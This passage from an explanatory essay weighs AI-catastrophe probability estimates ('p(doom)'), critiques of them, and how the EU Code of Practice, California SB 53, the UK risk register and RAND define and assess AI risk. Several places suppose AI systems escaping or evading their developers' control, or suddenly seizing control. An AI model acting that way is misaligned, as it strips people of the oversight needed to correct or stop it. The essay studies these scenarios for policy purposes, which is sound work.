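| Dependence | Two-world model, in which a shared cause makes A and B more likely together. The total is 10% if humanity could never recover from both |
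| Range | About 5% to 21% if the onset figure for A is three times too high or too low |
| Evidence that would change it | A's onset rises to 12.5% if companies build AI capable of escaping control, and to 25% if some of it tries to escape |

The total of 9% to 10% looks precise only because it takes the inputs as given. Changing one input by a factor of three widens the range to 5% to 21%, so an analyst who published only the total would seem to know far more than they do. The report should also explain what kind of range it gives. This one shows how much an error in one input could change the total, and it doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the right answer lies within it.

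A single recovery probability would hide useful information. In the two-world model, humanity avoids a permanent outcome in about 61% of the futures that contain a catastrophe, but this figure is far from the estimate for either A or B.

Writing down the definitions also shows that the invented list omits the possibility that AI systems seize control suddenly without killing many people. This fits none of the three scenarios, because it isn't gradual and doesn't meet the table's definition of a catastrophe. The analyst should either add it or state that the total leaves it out.

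The figures in the last row come from the step model of scenario A, with each step set to 100% once it has happened. Publishing such figures in advance lets readers check later whether the analyst responded to the evidence.

### The case against using the numbers

Even a complete report may not justify government action. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) object to governments relying on these forecasts, though not to researchers or companies making them. Their reason is that a government has to justify its policies to the people they disadvantage. For example, if it restricts the release of AI models that anyone can download and modify, it owes the people who would have benefited from those models a better reason than a probability nobody can explain.

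Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability, one of which is induction from similar past cases, as insurers do. Forecasters have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A deductive estimate relies on a trustworthy theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how impacts become less frequent with size, so they can estimate how often impacts larger than any observed will happen. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and politics.

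That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's own judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor note that these figures differ by a factor of at least 100, even after months of discussion among the participants. They also read the participants' reasons and found speculation of the kind anyone might offer.

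Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record couldn't make up for weak reasons, because scoring hardly penalizes people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the second forecaster is wrong on only one question in 100, and by less than a percentage point. If the two answer different sets of questions, each would need to answer roughly 1/ε⁴ questions for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score, where ε is the lowest probability the second forecaster gives. With ε at 0.01, that is a hundred million questions. With the Brier score, another common scoring rule, the number is 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

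These numbers are so large mainly because almost all the questions are about ordinary events. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent rare events. If 1% is right, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A few hundred questions about rare events could therefore reveal the habit. But passing such a test wouldn't show that a forecaster judges AI well, so that part of the objection still stands.

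Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher figure. They deliberately don't discuss reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others' freedom. That principle is reasonable for making laws, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk.

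Shendruk puts the objection more bluntly, calling p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She also thinks it distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. The AI Incident Database has collected more than 1,600 reports of actual or near harm, including one of scammers using deepfakes of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Shendruk is right that nobody has measured p(doom). The distraction might be real too, but it would be a problem even if Hubinger's 10% were well founded, so it isn't evidence that the 10% is too high.

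In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) asks what the forecasts are for. He retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but didn't think seriously about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast would not have helped them much. Similarly, a government can't tell from a 10% probability of catastrophe alone whether to secure laboratories or build emergency switches for data centres. This is a strong objection to reporting only a total, but a weaker one to reporting each scenario separately.

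Harford sees more promise in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. AI forecasters in the project estimate the chance of disasters of different sizes, from those that kill a thousand people to those that kill a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance that AI causes a disaster of the largest size at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. People can observe the smaller disasters and might learn something from them about the larger ones.

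In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal explains why this may not work for extinction. AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend would describe existing technology rather than the future systems that people fear. We can still use the smaller disasters to check whether a forecaster is good at predicting disasters of that size.

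### Deciding without a number

A government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide what to do about it, and its decision may imply a probability. Suppose a safeguard costs C and would remove a share r of the risk of a disaster that would cause a loss of L. The safeguard is worth its cost if the probability of the disaster is higher than

C / (r × L)

For example, a safeguard that costs $10 billion and halves the risk of a $10 trillion disaster is worth buying if the probability of the disaster without it is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the safeguard as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower. It might also have other reasons for rejecting it, such as doubts about the law or about whether the safeguard would work.

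According to Narayanan and Kapoor, whether it matters if policymakers believe 1% instead of 0.01% depends on how they use the figure. Here it matters a great deal, because the safeguard is worth $50 billion at 1% but only $0.5 billion at 0.01%. A government unsure which estimate to use can't decide whether to buy the safeguard from this calculation. But if the safeguard cost $100 million, it would be worth buying at either estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

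One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay suggested that policies should also do well if the risk is high. The same reader questioned how they could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger when they consider the forecasts so unreliable. Judging whether a policy raises or lowers a risk can be easier than judging how large the risk is, but it also requires evidence.

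Giving a number also helps people notice disagreements that they might miss if they used only words. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her outlook as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. The British government's risk register labels any likelihood between 5% and 25% "High". If Khan had said only that she was optimistic, listeners might never have discovered how much danger she had in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor instead take her remark as evidence that people interpret the same number very differently, so giving numbers doesn't communicate much.

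Hickman (2024), in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, argues that probabilities let us track who predicts AI progress accurately, and can be used alongside scenarios and descriptions in words. Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus, so she has an interest in defending them, but a forecaster who says only that something "may" happen is hard to score.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a problem with using p(doom) to choose a policy. A government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which requires a baseline. For asteroids, the baseline is what would happen if nobody tried to deflect them. AI has no such obvious baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here. A more modest conclusion is that an analyst should describe two specific policies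 and estimate the risk under each, as Saeri and colleagues did.

### How Gowers used a probability

The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman was setting up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and invited Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers agreed, partly because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and wanted more people to think seriously about the question.

Tsimerman's case for the institute, as Gowers reports it, is based on a reduction in the risk rather than on its level. A cut of 0.1 percentage points saves the same eight million lives in expectation whether the risk falls from 30% to 29.9% or from 1% to 0.9%. p(doom) still matters because it limits how large the cut can be. If the whole risk were only 0.01%, eliminating it would save about 800,000 lives in expectation. The 0.1-point figure is also hypothetical and has no firmer basis than the forecasts that Narayanan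 and Kapoor criticize.

The level of risk also mattered to Gowers because of the moral responsibilities it might bring. He had avoided the subject partly because he feared having to face them. If he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he would feel obliged to make a big effort to prevent it. A 0.01% chance would hardly create the same obligation, so even a rough estimate can affect how much time or money someone devotes to the problem.

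He also describes the debate in layers, starting with the objections that first come to mind, then the standard answers to them, then the replies to those answers. Until recently, he says, his own arguments against the risk came from the first layer. Readers can't tell from a percentage alone which layers a forecaster has considered. Someone who has never heard the standard answers and someone who has studied and rejected them might both say 1%. This supports the critics' demand that forecasters explain their numbers.

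Gowers could join a panel based on a rough guess because joining was a small commitment and he could leave. A government that bans a technology burdens other people and may find the ban hard to reverse, so it needs better evidence.

### What governments and laws ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits developers that sign it to many of the steps an analyst would take, including writing scenarios for each serious risk, modelling how the harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity. They must use "state of the art" methods, but as Jackson and colleagues note, experts don't agree on what those are. The estimate can be a probability distribution or just a word such as "moderate", so a developer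 can comply without publishing or even calculating a percentage.

Developers decide whether a risk is acceptable by setting tiers based mainly on what a model can do and adding a safety margin. Before releasing a model, they must explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider its risks acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions in which that explanation would no longer hold, much like the last row of the invented report. Any public version is a summary without sensitive details.

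*California SB 53* (2025) sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the forecasting tournaments do. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The definition contains no numerical probability, and it excludes scenario C because a gradual loss of influence is not a single incident.

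The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) covers 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials score the impact of each acute risk from 1 to 5 and place its likelihood in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. They assess malicious risks over two years and others over five, because malicious threats can change more quickly.

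The different horizons can make risks hard to compare. Suppose the yearly risk in the invented example is steady. Scenario A's 10% over 25 years is then about 2.1% over five years, which falls in the 1% to 5% band. Scenario B is malicious, so it is assessed over two years, and its 8% becomes about 0.7%, one band lower. Over five years it would be 1.7%, in the same band as A. A reader who ignored the horizons would overestimate the difference between the two risks.

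The government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that it assesses by a separate method. Officials must also consider how AI could make acute emergencies worse. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the government that the 2025 edition already mentioned AI as a chronic risk and that all risks were under review. The guide to the 2026 edition still describes AI this way.

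A 2022 US law requires an assessment of global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. RAND did the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Henry Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues (2024) estimate that the largest kind of volcanic eruption happens about once every 15,000 years, or a chance of about 0.2% in 30 years. For nuclear war, they report estimates for this century that range from negligible to more than 80%. For AI, they give no figure and call the likelihood "deeply uncertain", because there is little evidence and much depends on human decisions.

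Willis and colleagues separate measures that prevent a disaster from measures that help people respond and recover. For AI, they mark response and recovery "not applicable" because nobody knows what form the disaster would take. That seems too pessimistic. Some preparations, such as the supplies of food and medicine that Gruetzemacher recommends, would help in many kinds of disaster.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries support, reviews research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* lists growing concerns about deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks among the report's findings. Growing concern suggests that a risk may be rising, but an analyst needs more information to estimate its probability.

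The table compares the four documents that set out a way to assess or define risk. None of them separates the probability of an AI catastrophe from the probability of recovering from it.

| Document | How it expresses likelihood | Recovery | Combined scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Numbers, bands or words | No separate probability, but developers consider whether harm would be hard to reverse | Developers judge each risk and the overall risk, without a set formula |
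| California's SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material" | Not part of the definition | Only single incidents count |
| UK register | Five bands | No separate probability | Eight linked scenarios |
| RAND assessment | Rates or ranges for some hazards, none for AI | A separate category, marked "not applicable" for AI | Describes how hazards interact and how AI could worsen other risks |

### Numerical limits on risk

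Some industries have limits that combine a level of harm with a probability. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as an intolerable risk if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Aviation regulators are stricter, and expect any failure that would destroy a large passenger aircraft to have a probability of around one in a billion or less per hour of flight. California's law uses almost the same number of deaths as the British limit but sets no frequency, so a developer and a regulator could agree on the probability of an incident and still disagree about whether the risk was "material".

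Limiting the risk from each AI developer doesn't by itself limit the total risk. If ten developers each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing such an accident every year, and the accidents were independent, the chance of at least one in 25 years would be about 5%. A regulator that wants to limit the total has to account for the number of developers when it sets individual limits, and allow for the possibility that all the developers rely on the same faulty safeguard.

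The British regulator also treats an industrial risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for a member of the public. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in a decade is at least 1% a year for everyone alive if spread evenly, about 100 times that limit. Anyone who accepts his figure would therefore have to consider AI far too dangerous by the standards applied to a chemical plant. But an engineer can often support an estimate for a chemical plant with records of how valves and pumps fail, and Hubinger has no comparable records.

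Uncertainty in the estimates is the main obstacle to a numerical limit for AI. If a developer's honest estimate ranges from 0.01% to 1% a year, a regulator can't tell whether the developer meets a limit of 0.02%. In 2024 the governance researchers Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that companies decide how much risk is too much and use that to help set limits on what a model may be able to do without stronger safeguards. They would rely mainly on the capability limits for decisions about particular models, because they can test capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risk. The EU Code's tiers work in a similar way, although a developer doesn't have to derive them from a probability.

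Jackson and colleagues describe another approach, which treats some risks as intolerable whatever their probability. It draws on the international bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines. Banning a particular use of AI avoids having to estimate a tiny probability, but the approach is harder to apply to loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending it. A regulator would have to ban systems that might escape, and then decide how small the chance of escape must be for a system to be allowed.
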